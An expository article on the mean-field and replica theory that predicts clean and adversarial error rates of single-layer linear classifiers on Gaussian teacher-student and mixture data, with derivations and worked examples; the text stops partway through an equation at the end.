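# Mean-field theory of single-layer classifiers: predicting accuracy and adversarial robustness

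## What the theory predicts

The mean-field theory of single-layer classifiers predicts how often a simple trained classifier makes mistakes on new inputs, with or without slight alterations by an attacker. The theory began in statistical physics, and mathematicians later proved its results. It applies when the inputs come from a known random model and the number of input dimensions and the number of training examples are both large. Solving a small set of equations then gives the few numbers needed to calculate these error rates, without training or testing a classifier.

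### The classifier and its errors

A single-layer classifier (textbooks also call it a perceptron or a linear classifier) takes an input x with d entries, multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the products. The sum, suitably scaled, is the score

s = w·x/√d,

where w is the vector of weights. The predicted label is the sign of the score, +1 or −1. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784. Dividing by √d keeps the score of order one, however large d is, as long as the entries and the weights are of order one themselves. The inputs with score zero form a flat surface, the decision boundary.

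Training chooses the weights. Given n examples with known labels y = ±1, the usual method minimises

Σ ℓ(y, s) + λ‖w‖²/2.

The first term adds up a loss ℓ over the examples. The second, the regularisation, keeps the weights small, and its strength λ limits how closely the classifier can fit the chance features of one training set. Three losses are standard: the square loss ½(y − s)², the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−ys)) and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − ys). All three depend only on the product ys, which is positive exactly when the prediction is right. They differ most on easy examples. For an example with ys = 3, which is correct by a wide margin, the square loss is 2, the logistic loss is about 0.05 and the hinge loss is 0. All three are convex, so with λ above zero there is a single minimum, and the trained classifier is the same whichever algorithm finds it.

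The clean error is the probability that this classifier mislabels a fresh, unperturbed input. The adversarial error is the probability that some perturbation of size at most ε, the attacker's budget, makes the prediction wrong. The two errors are equal when the budget is zero. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) splits the adversarial error into the clean error plus a boundary error, which is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but an allowed perturbation could make it wrong. If a classifier mislabels 10% of inputs and an attacker could change its correct prediction on another 15%, its adversarial error is 25%.

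### Why a few numbers are enough

An error rate presupposes a true label. In the teacher-student model a hidden weight vector w⋆, the teacher, supplies it: the true label of x is the sign of w⋆·x/√d, and the trained classifier is the student. (The other common choice, the Gaussian mixture, gives each class its own cloud of inputs.) Suppose the entries of x are independent standard Gaussian variables. The teacher's score and the student's score are then two weighted sums of the same d Gaussians, which makes them a jointly Gaussian pair with mean zero. Three constants fix the distribution of such a pair, two variances and a covariance:

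ρ = w⋆·w⋆/d, q = w·w/d, m = w⋆·w/d.

Most of the reduction is already here. An input may have ten thousand entries, but it bears on whether student and teacher agree only through two scores. The constant ρ belongs to the teacher and is part of the model. The overlap m and the squared norm q describe the student, and physicists call them order parameters, their word for the few averages that characterise a large system. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, give the clean error in terms of them:

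clean error = (1/π) arccos( m/√(ρq) ).

In the formula, m/√(ρq) is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. The two decision boundaries enclose a pair of opposite wedges in which the labels disagree. The error is the share of all directions that these wedges take up, which equals the angle divided by π. At a cosine of 0, the student has learned nothing and the error is 50%. The error is 14.4% at a cosine of 0.9 and still 4.5% at 0.99.

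Predicting the adversarial error requires little more. The largest change in score an attacker can force depends on the budget and the weights but not on the input, so an attack amounts to moving every student score a fixed distance towards the wrong side of the decision boundary. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, therefore write their error rates under attack as two-dimensional integrals over the same Gaussian pair.

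For a given w, the clean-error formula is exact in any dimension d. Large d matters because w depends on a random training set, so m and q vary from one training set to another. Both are averages over d coordinates, and this variation shrinks as d grows. Aubin and colleagues proved that, for convex losses with the regularisation above, m and q converge to definite values in the proportional limit, where n and d grow without bound while the sample ratio α = n/d stays fixed. These values solve equations that contain only α, λ, the loss and the teacher's constants. The ratio is held fixed because with far more examples than dimensions the student would match the teacher almost perfectly, and with far fewer it would learn almost nothing.

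Predictions derived in the infinite-dimensional limit are already accurate at moderate dimensions. Aubin and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic data with d = 1,000 and averaged 20 runs. The results agreed closely with the theory, and they omitted the error bars because these were barely visible. Vilucchio and colleagues report good agreement for attacked errors at d = 500. Ordinary images have at least 500 pixels, so dimension is unlikely to be the main obstacle to applying the theory to them. Whether images behave like Gaussian inputs is a separate and harder question.

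### What "mean field" means

The term "mean-field" comes from the physics of magnets. Each atom in a magnet behaves like a small needle that the other needles pull into line, and nobody can follow every pull separately. The mean-field method replaces the pulls on one atom by their average. The average pull depends on how well the atoms line up, which in turn depends on the average pull, so the two must agree. An equation that expresses this agreement is called self-consistent. In the simplest case, the alignment M solves M = tanh(JM/T), where J is the strength of the pull and T is the temperature. For J/T = 1.5, the positive solution is M ≈ 0.86, and substituting this value into the right side gives 0.86 again. *Spin Glasses*, a physics text on disordered magnets, treats the method as an approximation when forces have short range, and as exact when every element interacts with every other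 and the forces scale suitably with the size of the system.

Single-layer classifiers on Gaussian data are among the cases where mean-field theory is exact. Each training example's score depends on all d weights, so changing one weight shifts the best values of the others. But each weight contributes only about 1/√d of any score, so the rest of the system affects it through averages.

Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, turned this into a derivation. He started with a large system of weights and training patterns and added one new pattern. Before the new pattern influences the weights, its score is Gaussian, with a spread that the order parameters fix. He then added one new weight and worked out how the existing patterns constrain it. In a large system the new weight is no different from the others, so its averages must reproduce the original order parameters,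 which closes the equations. The argument requires the weights to be only weakly correlated with one another, and likewise the patterns' scores. Mézard showed that these two conditions are the physical content of an assumption that looks purely formal in the replica method, the non-rigorous method physicists more often use to reach the same result. *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) points out that the unknowns are easy to interpret for a student learning from a teacher. They are the length of the student's weights, the student's overlap with the teacher, and the overlap between two students drawn from the same trained family.

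Much of the current literature uses "mean field" in a different sense, for theories of networks whose layers become infinitely wide. Huang and Deng (2026) survey these theories in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. In the infinite-width limit, a randomly initialised network becomes a Gaussian process, and under some scalings training becomes regression with a fixed kernel. Dynamical versions of the theory track the hidden units when training changes what they represent. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018), for example, describes training with an equation for how the population of hidden units evolves. A single-layer classifier has no hidden units, so the infinite-width limit does not apply to it.

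The shared vocabulary is most confusing where both theories deal with attacks. *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) studies deep networks with random initial weights and assumes nothing about the distribution of the data. It derives upper bounds on the adversarial loss and results about the early stage of training. The single-layer theory instead treats the data as random, follows the weights to the minimum of the training loss, and gives error rates.

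### An exact value instead of a bound

Statistical learning theory also provides a guarantee about how many examples are enough. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For single-layer classifiers it equals d, so with high probability the test error exceeds the training error by at most a constant times √(d/n) = 1/√α. This bound holds for any input distribution and any labelling rule, and for all weight vectors at once.

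The mean-field calculation lacks that generality but gives a numerical error rate. The max-margin classifier separates the training examples with the widest possible gap, and logistic and hinge training approach it as λ goes to zero. For the teacher-student model with large α, Aubin and colleagues found that this classifier's error is 0.500/α, while the lowest error any method can reach is 0.4417/α. With 100 examples per dimension, these errors are about 0.5% and 0.44%. The VC guarantee at the same α is 10% times a constant.

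An earlier replica calculation, which Aubin and colleagues cite, indicates that for some weight vectors the gap shrinks only as 1/√α, so no guarantee that covers all weight vectors can do better. Training doesn't end up at those vectors. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (Abbara, Aubin and colleagues, 2019) gives another explanation for why the guarantee is pessimistic. It uses the Rademacher complexity, a tighter measure than the VC dimension, which records how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. Single-layer classifiers can fit such labels perfectly up to α = 2. Below that ratio the resulting bound is 1 and excludes nothing, even though a student learning from a teacher already does better than chance.

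Exact curves can also show features that a bound hides. With unregularised least-squares training, the error rises to 50% at α = 1 and then falls, so just below α = 1 more data makes the classifier worse. Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, remark that a quantity with a smooth upper bound need not be smooth itself. They also note that the physics approach often needs strong assumptions about the distribution of the data. A VC bound applies to real photographs, whereas 0.500/α holds for Gaussian inputs with a linear teacher, and anyone who wants to apply it elsewhere has to check it. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, combined the two approaches by using ideas from physics to derive bounds that are in many cases considerably tighter than the VC ones.

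### History and order of work

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner started the field in 1987 and 1988 by calculating what fraction of all possible weight vectors classifies a set of random patterns correctly. She found that single-layer classifiers reach their limit at two patterns per weight, the α = 2 of the coin-toss labels. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) turned from storage to learning and studied how the error on new examples falls as the training set grows. They concluded that the number of examples generally has to grow in proportion to the number of weights for the error to drop by a finite amount, which makes α the natural variable. Many of these results were beyond the rigorous mathematics of the time, as *Neural networks* (2023) notes, and machine-learning researchers soon turned to support vector machines and VC-style analysis.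 For proofs of Gardner's results, *Variational Bounds for Perceptron Learning from Structured Data* (2026) cites work by Talagrand from 2000 and 2002 and a rigorous solution by Shcherbina and Tirozzi from 2003. Most of the proofs for trained classifiers and regressions date from the 2010s, and Aubin and colleagues built on them in 2020. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025) has since extended the proofs to some non-convex losses. The theory began to cover adversarial attacks around 2020, when Javanmard and colleagues analysed the trade-off between clean and adversarial error in linear models. Tanner and colleagues later allowed for features that differ in how useful they are and how easily an attacker can change them.

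To predict a classifier's errors, one first chooses a random model for the inputs and labels, then solves the self-consistent equations for m and q at the given α, λ and loss, and then puts the solution into the formulas for clean and adversarial error. Adversarial training changes the equations but not the error formulas. For real data, one also trains a classifier on that data and checks whether its errors match the predictions.

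## Choosing a model of the data

Predicting an error rate requires a model of how inputs and their labels are generated. Most papers use one of two. In the teacher-student model, a fixed rule assigns a label to each input. In the Gaussian mixture, the label is drawn first, and the input is the mean of that class plus noise. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, solved adversarial training for both models with one proof technique, so one can choose whichever model better resembles the data.

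### Two ways to produce a label

The simplest teacher-student model draws x from a standard Gaussian and labels it with the sign of the teacher's score, w⋆·x/√d. The label is then a function of the input. The same x always gets the same y, and a student that finds the teacher's direction makes no mistakes. Real labels are rarely that clean, so Tanner and colleagues add noise to the teacher's score before taking its sign:

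y = sign(w⋆·x/√d + τξ),

where ξ is a standard Gaussian variable and τ sets the noise level. Statisticians call this a probit model. The probability of the label +1 is Φ(w⋆·x/(τ√d)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. The noise mostly flips labels close to the teacher's decision boundary. In the formula for the clean error, it replaces ρ by ρ + τ²:

clean error = (1/π) arccos( m/√((ρ + τ²)q) ).

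Even a student identical to the teacher now makes errors, with probability (1/π) arctan(τ/√ρ). For ρ = 1, this minimum error rate is 1.6% at τ = 0.05, the value used in Tanner and colleagues' experiments, and 14.8% at τ = 0.5.

A Gaussian mixture with two classes draws y = ±1 first and then sets

x = yμ + z,

where μ is a fixed vector and z is Gaussian noise. The classes form two clouds, centred on μ and −μ, and the clouds overlap. An input halfway between the centres could have come from either class, so every classifier makes some mistakes. If the classes are equally common and the noise is standard Gaussian, the best rule picks the nearer centre. Its error, as *The interplay of signal-to-noise ratio and variance misspecification in Gaussian mixtures* (2026) derives, is ½ erfc(r/√2), which equals Φ(−r), with r = |μ|. That is 15.9% at r = 1, 2.3% at r = 2 and 0.13% at r = 3. For noise with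 a covariance matrix Σ, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives the error of the best linear rule as Φ(−√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)), so a given distance between the centres counts for more in directions with little noise.

In a balanced mixture with standard Gaussian noise, Bayes' rule gives the probability that x belongs to class +1 as 1/(1 + e^(−2μ·x)). The mixture is therefore equivalent to a noisy teacher that points along μ, with inputs whose distribution has two peaks in that direction. Few inputs fall between the two clusters, so only 1.1% of inputs in a mixture with r = 2 lie within a distance of 0.1 of the teacher's decision boundary, compared with 8.0% of standard Gaussian inputs. A student that has learned the right direction is thus far more vulnerable to small perturbations in the teacher-student model, and using that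 model for clustered data will overestimate vulnerability.

One advantage of the teacher-student model for studying adversarial attacks is that it assigns a true label to every possible input, including perturbed ones. This makes it possible to check whether an attack changed the true label or only the student's prediction. In a mixture model, a perturbed input has only a probability of belonging to each class.

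The mixture suits data whose classes form clusters. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, cite two findings that support using it for real classification tasks. First, the features that deep networks learn tend to collapse into well-separated clusters, which the last layer classifies linearly. Second, data from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, behave like Gaussian mixtures. Their version of the model allows any fixed number of classes, each with its own mean and covariance. When two classes differ in covariance, the best boundary between them is generally curved, which a single-layer classifier cannot reproduce.

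A mixture model can also include label noise, with some labels flipped at random. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) analyses flips whose probability depends on the class. The correction that is optimal for such flips in low dimension fails badly when n and d are comparable.

### Adding structure to the inputs

Independent standard Gaussian entries are a poor description of an image, in which neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, therefore solved the teacher-student model for an arbitrary covariance matrix Σ. The constants that describe the two scores become

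ρ = w⋆ᵀΣw⋆/d, m = w⋆ᵀΣw/d, q = wᵀΣw/d.

The clean-error formula keeps its form because it still depends on the two variances and the covariance of the scores. The equations for m and q need more information about the data, but much less than the full covariance matrix Σ. The eigenvectors of Σ are directions along which the inputs vary independently, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. Rotating the coordinates does not change the penalty ‖w‖², so the eigenvectors can serve as axes. The equations then require only the eigenvalues and the teacher's component along each eigenvector. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, this replaces 307,720 distinct variances and covariances with 784 pairs of numbers.

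Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues also let the teacher and the student use different features of the same input. This covers the common case where the label depends on details the classifier never receives.

In natural images the eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i^(−β). Tanner and colleagues also study this case in one experiment, with β = 1.5 and d = 1,000. The largest eigenvalue then accounts for 39% of the total variance, and the ten largest account for 78%.

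A spectrum leaves open which directions an attacker can exploit. Tanner and colleagues' block feature model includes this information in a simple form. It divides the d inputs into k blocks and gives each block four constants:

- ψ, the variance of the inputs in the block;
- t, the variance of the teacher's weights on them, which measures how much the label depends on the block;
- Υ, which sets how far an attacker can push these inputs;
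- Δ, which sets how strongly adversarial training defends them.

The attacker may use any perturbation δ for which the sum of δᵢ²/Υᵢ over all inputs is at most ε². A larger Υ for a block therefore allows larger perturbations of its inputs. The constant Δ has the same role in the artificial attacks used for training.

Two averages describe how such data respond to attack. Usefulness U is the average of y times the teacher's score, and robustness R is the same average after the worst allowed perturbation. If block ℓ contains a fraction φ of the inputs, then

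U = √(2/π) · ρ/√(ρ + τ²), R = U − ε√a,

where ρ is the sum of φψt over the blocks and a is the sum of φΥt. The input variance ψ enters ρ but not a, and this is how usefulness and robustness come apart. Tanner and colleagues compare, among others, a single block with ψ = 0.5 and t = 2 and a single block with ψ = 2 and t = 0.5. Both have ρ = 1, and at τ = 0.05 both have a usefulness of 0.80. Under an attack with Υ = 1 and ε = 0.2, however, the robustness is 0.51 for the low-variance block and 0.66 for the high-variance one. When the inputs vary little and the teacher's weights are large, a push of a given size moves the teacher's score further.

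The same measures apply to each block when there are two. Suppose the blocks are equally large and have variances 5 and 0.2, with t = Υ = 1 and ε and τ as before. The high-variance block has a usefulness of 1.24 and a robustness of 1.10. The other block has a usefulness of 0.05 and a robustness of −0.09, so an attacker who perturbs only that block can more than cancel its average contribution. Earlier work on deep networks, from which Tanner and colleagues take the distinction, attributes adversarial vulnerability to such features, which help predict the label but fail under attack.

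Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues studied a mixture with similar structure, in which only 10% of the entries of μ are nonzero and these informative entries have a different noise variance from the rest. They compared the usual squared penalty on the weights with a penalty on their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The absolute-value penalty gave clearly lower errors when the informative entries were no noisier than the others, and about the same errors when they were noisier. This difference would not have appeared with independent, identically distributed inputs and a dense μ.

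### What the assumptions buy

The error formula requires only that the two scores be jointly Gaussian, which Gaussian inputs guarantee. A score is a sum of d small terms, so by the central limit theorem it can be close to Gaussian even when individual pixels are not. This argument fails if a few directions with non-Gaussian noise dominate the score, as can happen in linear factor mixtures. Taheri and colleagues call the Gaussian assumption crucial for their analysis, but their experiments suggest that it can be relaxed to sub-Gaussian inputs, whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian. Tests on images are needed to determine whether they are close enough to Gaussian.

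The training examples are independent of one another, so averages over the training set converge to their expected values. The test input is also independent of the training set, so its score is Gaussian given w. A training set that contains many near-copies of the same photographs violates the first assumption, so its nominal α overstates how much data the classifier has.

With α fixed, the amount of data still affects the classifier's performance in the limit. The estimate of each weight becomes more accurate as n grows, but the number of weights grows at the same rate, so their combined error does not vanish.

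If the loss is convex and λ is above zero, the theory does not depend on how an algorithm reaches the minimum. Adversarial training also requires that the loss never increase with ys, so that the worst perturbation is always the one that lowers ys the most. The logistic and hinge losses meet this requirement, but the square loss does not, because it rises once ys exceeds 1. For general mixtures, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues also assume that the self-consistent equations have exactly one solution.

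The separation between the classes, r = |μ|, has to stay fixed at order one as d grows. A typical entry of μ then has size r/√d. For r = 2 and d = 784 that is 0.07, against noise of size 1, so no single pixel is enough to identify the class and the classifier has to combine weak evidence from all of them. If r grew with d, the error would tend to zero, and if r shrank towards zero, the error would approach 50%. In the teacher-student model, keeping ρ and τ fixed serves the same purpose.

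The theory also needs conditions on the covariance spectrum. Taheri and colleagues require all eigenvalues to stay between two positive constants, and the eigenvalues and the signal's components to converge to a joint limiting distribution as d grows. Sums over d directions then become averages over that distribution, and no single direction has a noticeable share of the variance. Tanner and colleagues impose similar conditions on the attack and defence matrices, which must also be independent of the teacher.

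A power law with β above 1 breaks this condition. For inputs with entries of order one, the total variance is proportional to d, and with β = 1.5 the largest eigenvalue accounts for almost 40% of it in any dimension. The limit theorem therefore doesn't cover such data. Tanner and colleagues use these spectra at a fixed d of 1,000, where the equations are an approximation that has to be checked against simulations.

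### A case worked by hand

For one simple classifier the whole calculation fits on a page. Take the mixture x = yμ + z with |μ| = r and standard Gaussian noise. Let the weights be the average of y·x over the training set:

w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

This averaging rule turns the examples of class −1 around, so that all examples point towards μ, and takes their mean. Since yᵢ² = 1, each term is yᵢxᵢ = μ + yᵢzᵢ. Changing the sign of a standard Gaussian vector does not alter its distribution, so the average is

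w = μ + g/√n,

where g is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian variables. Every weight equals the corresponding entry of μ plus an estimation error with variance 1/n.

Now take a fresh input x = yμ + z. The prediction is right when y(w·x) is positive, and

y(w·x) = w·μ + y(w·z).

For a given w, the right side is Gaussian with mean w·μ and variance |w|², so the accuracy is Φ(w·μ/|w|). This expression is exact for any w and any d. The factor 1/√d in the definition of the score cancels.

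What remains is to find w·μ and |w|² for the averaging rule. Substituting w gives

w·μ = r² + (μ·g)/√n,

|w|² = r² + 2(μ·g)/√n + |g|²/n.

The quantity μ·g is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation r. Divided by √n, it has size r/√(αd), so it vanishes as d grows, both in w·μ and in |w|². The last term behaves differently. It contains |g|², a sum of d squares that each average 1, which equals d give or take about √(2d). Dividing by n gives 1/α, with a relative fluctuation of √(2/d). The fluctuation vanishes, but 1/α stays. Each weight has a tiny estimation error, and there are so many weights that the errors add up to something of order one. In the limit,

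accuracy = Φ( r²/√(r² + 1/α) ).

| | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 | unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 61.8% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 84.1% |
| r = 2 | 85.7% | 96.3% | 97.6% | 97.7% |

If we multiply μ and w by √d, so that their entries are of order one, these quantities become the order parameters of the general theory: ρ = r², m = r² and q = r² + 1/α. For other losses, m and q come from self-consistent equations but play the same role. The neglected fluctuations are small in practice. With d = 1,000, α = 1 and r = 2, the standard deviation of the accuracy across training sets is about 0.08 percentage points.

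The 97.7% in the last column is the accuracy attainable when μ is known. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) points out that, for two classes, the averaging rule's error equals the lowest possible given only the training set and the fact that μ has a Gaussian distribution. The 1.4 points lost at α = 1 therefore come from having to estimate μ, and no training method can recover them.

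This also explains why regularised classifiers reach the lowest possible error in some cases, as Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) found in *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*. For balanced clusters with the same spherical noise, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues observed that the error approaches this optimum as λ grows without bound. A very large λ keeps all scores close to zero, where the standard losses are almost straight lines, so the minimum lies at a multiple of the sum of the yᵢxᵢ, as in the averaging rule. However, this result depends on the data being simple. When Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues gave the two clusters noise variances of 1/10 and 1/100, the best λ was finite and depended on α.

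The derivation also works for noise with covariance Σ. The accuracy for a given w becomes Φ(w·μ/√(wᵀΣw)), and *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) bounds the averaging rule's error by bounding the square of the same ratio. As d grows, w·μ still tends to r², while wᵀΣw tends to μᵀΣμ + tr(Σ²)/n, where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Suppose half the directions have variance 1.5 and half have 0.5, with μ spread evenly over both. For r = 2, the averaging rule reaches 96.0% accuracy at α = 1 and 97.7% with unlimited data. The best linear rule reaches 99.0% because it accounts for the noise level of each direction, which the averaging rule ignores.

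The textbook remedy is linear discriminant analysis, which estimates Σ and gives less weight to noisy directions. In high dimensions, the estimate of Σ is poor. Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen prove that linear discriminant analysis is then minimax sub-optimal, meaning another method has a lower worst-case error.

The model can also easily include randomly flipped labels. If each training label is wrong with probability p, the mean of yᵢxᵢ shrinks to (1 − 2p)μ while the noise stays the same. The formula still gives the accuracy on correctly labelled test inputs if the sample ratio α is replaced by α(1 − 2p)². With 10% of the labels wrong, the classifier is as accurate as one trained on 64% as many correctly labelled examples, and for r = 2 and α = 1 its accuracy drops from 96.3% to 95.5%.

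The formula also shows how much depends on keeping the class separation of order one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) also uses the averaging rule on a Gaussian mixture, but its classes are so far apart that a single training example is enough for good clean accuracy. With n = 1, the ratio inside Φ is about r²/√(r² + d), which is large only if r is well above d^(1/4), or 5.3 for d = 784. One example gives an accuracy of about 56% at r = 2 and about 99.9% at r = 10. With classes this far apart, clean error is almost useless for measuring the value of more data. Adversarial error is still useful, because the same paper proves that a low error under attack takes significantly more examples.

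## Deriving the equations for the trained weights

For the averaging rule, m and q followed directly from the explicit formula for the weights. Weights trained with the logistic or hinge loss have no such formula and are defined only as the minimiser of a function of d variables that depends on the random training set. The replica method replaces this minimisation with an average over all weight vectors, then takes a limit in which the average concentrates on the minimiser.

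The derivation below follows Aubin and colleagues and uses the simplest teacher-student model, with standard Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels. Write the regularised training loss as

L(w) = Σ ℓ(yᵢ, sᵢ) + λ‖w‖²/2,

with a convex loss ℓ and λ above zero.

### From a minimum to an average

Give every weight vector w the probability density

e^(−βL(w))/Z, where Z = ∫ e^(−βL(w)) dw.

Physicists call this a Gibbs measure and β the inverse temperature. When β is small, weight vectors with a high loss still have appreciable probability. As β grows, the measure concentrates on the minimiser of L, and −(log Z)/β tends to the minimum value of L. We can therefore find this minimum if we can compute the normaliser Z for large d.

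Since L is a sum of n terms and n is proportional to d, log Z is proportional to d. As d grows, (log Z)/d varies less from one training set to the next, so its average over training sets is also its value for almost any single training set.

Averaging Z before taking the logarithm would be much easier, but it gives a different number. For example, a product of 100 independent random factors, each equally likely to be 1/2 or 3/2, has an average of exactly 1, but with 50 factors of each kind the product is only about 6 × 10⁻⁷. Rare products with many large factors account for the average. Z behaves in the same way, because every training example multiplies the integrand by another random factor. Physicists call this shortcut the annealed approximation. Belcher, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022) examine it in *Generalisation and the Risk-Entropy Curve* for a student that picks at random among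 the weight vectors with the lowest training error. The shortcut predicts too high a test error, because a typical training set rules out more of the bad weight vectors than the average implies. They call the correction small but numerically significant for single-layer classifiers.

### Copies of the classifier

The replica trick makes the average of the logarithm tractable:

E[log Z] = lim (1/k) log E[Z^k] as k → 0.

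The identity holds because Z^k ≈ 1 + k log Z when k is small. For a whole number k, Z^k is a single integral over k weight vectors w¹, …, w^k, called replicas, which all share one training set. The plan is to find E[Z^k] for whole k and then let k go to zero in the resulting formula.

The training examples are independent, so the average over all of them is the n-th power of the average over one:

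E[Z^k] = ∫ dw¹ … dw^k e^(−βλ Σ‖wᵃ‖²/2) · ( E[e^(−β Σ ℓ(y, sᵃ))] )ⁿ.

Here sᵃ is the score that copy a gives to one random input, and both sums run over the k copies. For fixed weight vectors, the copies' scores and the teacher's score are jointly Gaussian, as in the derivation of the clean-error formula. The expectation in brackets therefore depends on the weight vectors only through the overlaps wᵃ·wᵇ/d and wᵃ·w⋆/d.

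This lets us group the weight vectors in the integral by their overlaps. The volume of weight vectors with a given table of overlaps scales exponentially with d, and so does the bracket's n-th power, because n = αd. Each table therefore contributes a term of the form e^(dΦ), and for large d the table with the dominant exponent, called the saddle point, determines the result. Computing the volumes requires one extra parameter for each overlap, which works like a Lagrange multiplier in constrained optimisation. These conjugate parameters are written with hats. Introducing them splits the integral over the weights into d separate integrals, one per coordinate.

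The table of overlaps still has about k²/2 unknown entries. Nothing distinguishes one copy from another, so the simplest guess is that they all have the same squared norm Q = wᵃ·wᵃ/d, the same overlap q with each other and the same overlap m with the teacher. This is the assumption of replica symmetry. Under it, each score has a shared part and a private part,

sᵃ = ω + √(Q − q) zₐ,

where ω has variance q and the zₐ are independent standard Gaussians. For fixed y and ω the copies no longer influence one another, and the bracket becomes E[A(y, ω)^k], with

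A(y, ω) = ∫ e^(−βℓ(y, s)) N(s; ω, Q − q) ds,

where N(s; ω, Q − q) is the Gaussian density with mean ω and variance Q − q. Now k appears only as an exponent, so the formula makes sense for any k, and (1/k) log E[A^k] tends to E[log A]. A random problem with nd input entries has become a one-dimensional integral inside an average over two Gaussian variables.

Replica symmetry is a guess. The calculation also has two unproven steps: it extends a formula for whole-number k to values near zero, and it takes the limits of k and d in the opposite order from the definition. Aubin and colleagues call these points crucial and say they are not rigorously justified.

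### The proximal operator

At zero temperature (β → ∞) all copies collapse onto the trained classifier, so Q approaches q. The gap closes in proportion to 1/β, and the product V = β(Q − q) stays finite. Substituting this into A gives an exponent of −β times

ℓ(y, s) + (s − ω)²/(2V).

For large β the smallest value of this expression dominates the integral. The smallest value is the Moreau envelope M(y, ω), and the s at which it occurs is the proximal operator:

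P(y, ω) = argminₛ { ℓ(y, s) + (s − ω)²/(2V) }.

Both have a concrete meaning. The variable ω is the score that an example would have received if it had not been in the training set. Adding it to the training set moves its score to P(y, ω). The example's own loss favours a higher ys (or, for the square loss, a value of ys near 1), while the other examples and the regularisation resist any change of the weights. In the formula this resistance acts like a spring with stiffness 1/V. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the balance of forces,

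P = ω + V f, with f = −ℓ′(y, P),

where ℓ′ is the derivative with respect to the score. The pull f measures how strongly the example acts on the weights, and V measures how far a score moves per unit of pull.

For the square loss, P = (ω + Vy)/(1 + V). For the hinge loss with y = +1, P = ω + V if ω < 1 − V, P = 1 if 1 − V ≤ ω ≤ 1, and P = ω if ω > 1. For the logistic loss with y = +1, P satisfies P = ω + V/(1 + e^P), which has no explicit solution but can be solved with a few Newton steps. The table gives P for an example with label +1 and V = 1.

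| | ω = −0.5 | ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| square loss | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| hinge loss | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| logistic loss | 0.00 | 3.05 |

All three losses raise the score of the misclassified example. For the example that is already right by a wide margin, the hinge loss leaves the score unchanged, the logistic loss barely changes it, and the square loss lowers it from 3 to 2. This unnecessary correction is one reason why least squares does worse than the other two on classification problems.

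The proximal operator also accounts for the gap between training and test performance. Scores of fresh inputs are distributed as ω, and scores of training examples as P(y, ω). With the square loss, y − P = (y − ω)/(1 + V), so the mean squared error on the training set equals the error on fresh data divided by (1 + V)², as Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues also find for ridge regression.

### The self-consistent equations

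Collecting all terms gives the minimum of L, divided by d, as the stationary value of

m m̂ − ½qV̂ + ½Vq̂ − (ρm̂² + q̂)/(2(λ + V̂)) + α E[M(y, ω)].

The average runs over the teacher's score s⋆ and ω, a Gaussian pair with variances ρ and q and covariance m, and y is the sign of s⋆. Setting the derivatives with respect to the three hatted parameters to zero yields

V = 1/(λ + V̂),

m = ρm̂/(λ + V̂),

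q = (ρm̂² + q̂)/(λ + V̂)².

The derivatives with respect to V, m and q yield

V̂ = −α E[∂f/∂ω],

q̂ = α E[f²],

m̂ = (α E[s⋆f] + mV̂)/ρ.

These six equations determine the trained classifier's clean error. The first three describe the weights and depend on the regularisation. They are what one would get if every trained weight had the form

wᵢ = (m̂w⋆ᵢ + √q̂ gᵢ)/(λ + V̂),

with independent standard Gaussian gᵢ. The trained weights are thus a rescaled copy of the teacher plus noise. Multiplying by w⋆ᵢ and averaging gives m, and squaring and averaging gives q. The cosine between student and teacher is √(ρm̂²/(ρm̂² + q̂)), so the clean error depends only on the ratio of m̂² to q̂.

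The other three equations describe the training examples and depend on the loss. The mean squared pull sets the noise q̂, and the part of the pulls aligned with the teacher sets the signal m̂. V̂ measures how quickly the pull weakens as a score improves. A larger V̂ makes the weights stiffer, because moving them would change many pulls at once. The pulls depend on V and the scores depend on m and q, so the two sets of equations must be solved together.

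The equations depend on the teacher only through ρ. Aubin and colleagues point out that a teacher whose weights are all +1 or −1 therefore gives the same predictions as a Gaussian one, as long as the regularisation is the squared norm.

Moving to inputs with covariance Σ changes only the equations for the weights. Let κ be an eigenvalue of Σ and θ the teacher's component along the corresponding eigenvector. In the notation used here, the result of Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues then reads

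V = ⟨κ/(λ + V̂κ)⟩,

m = m̂ ⟨κ²θ²/(λ + V̂κ)⟩,

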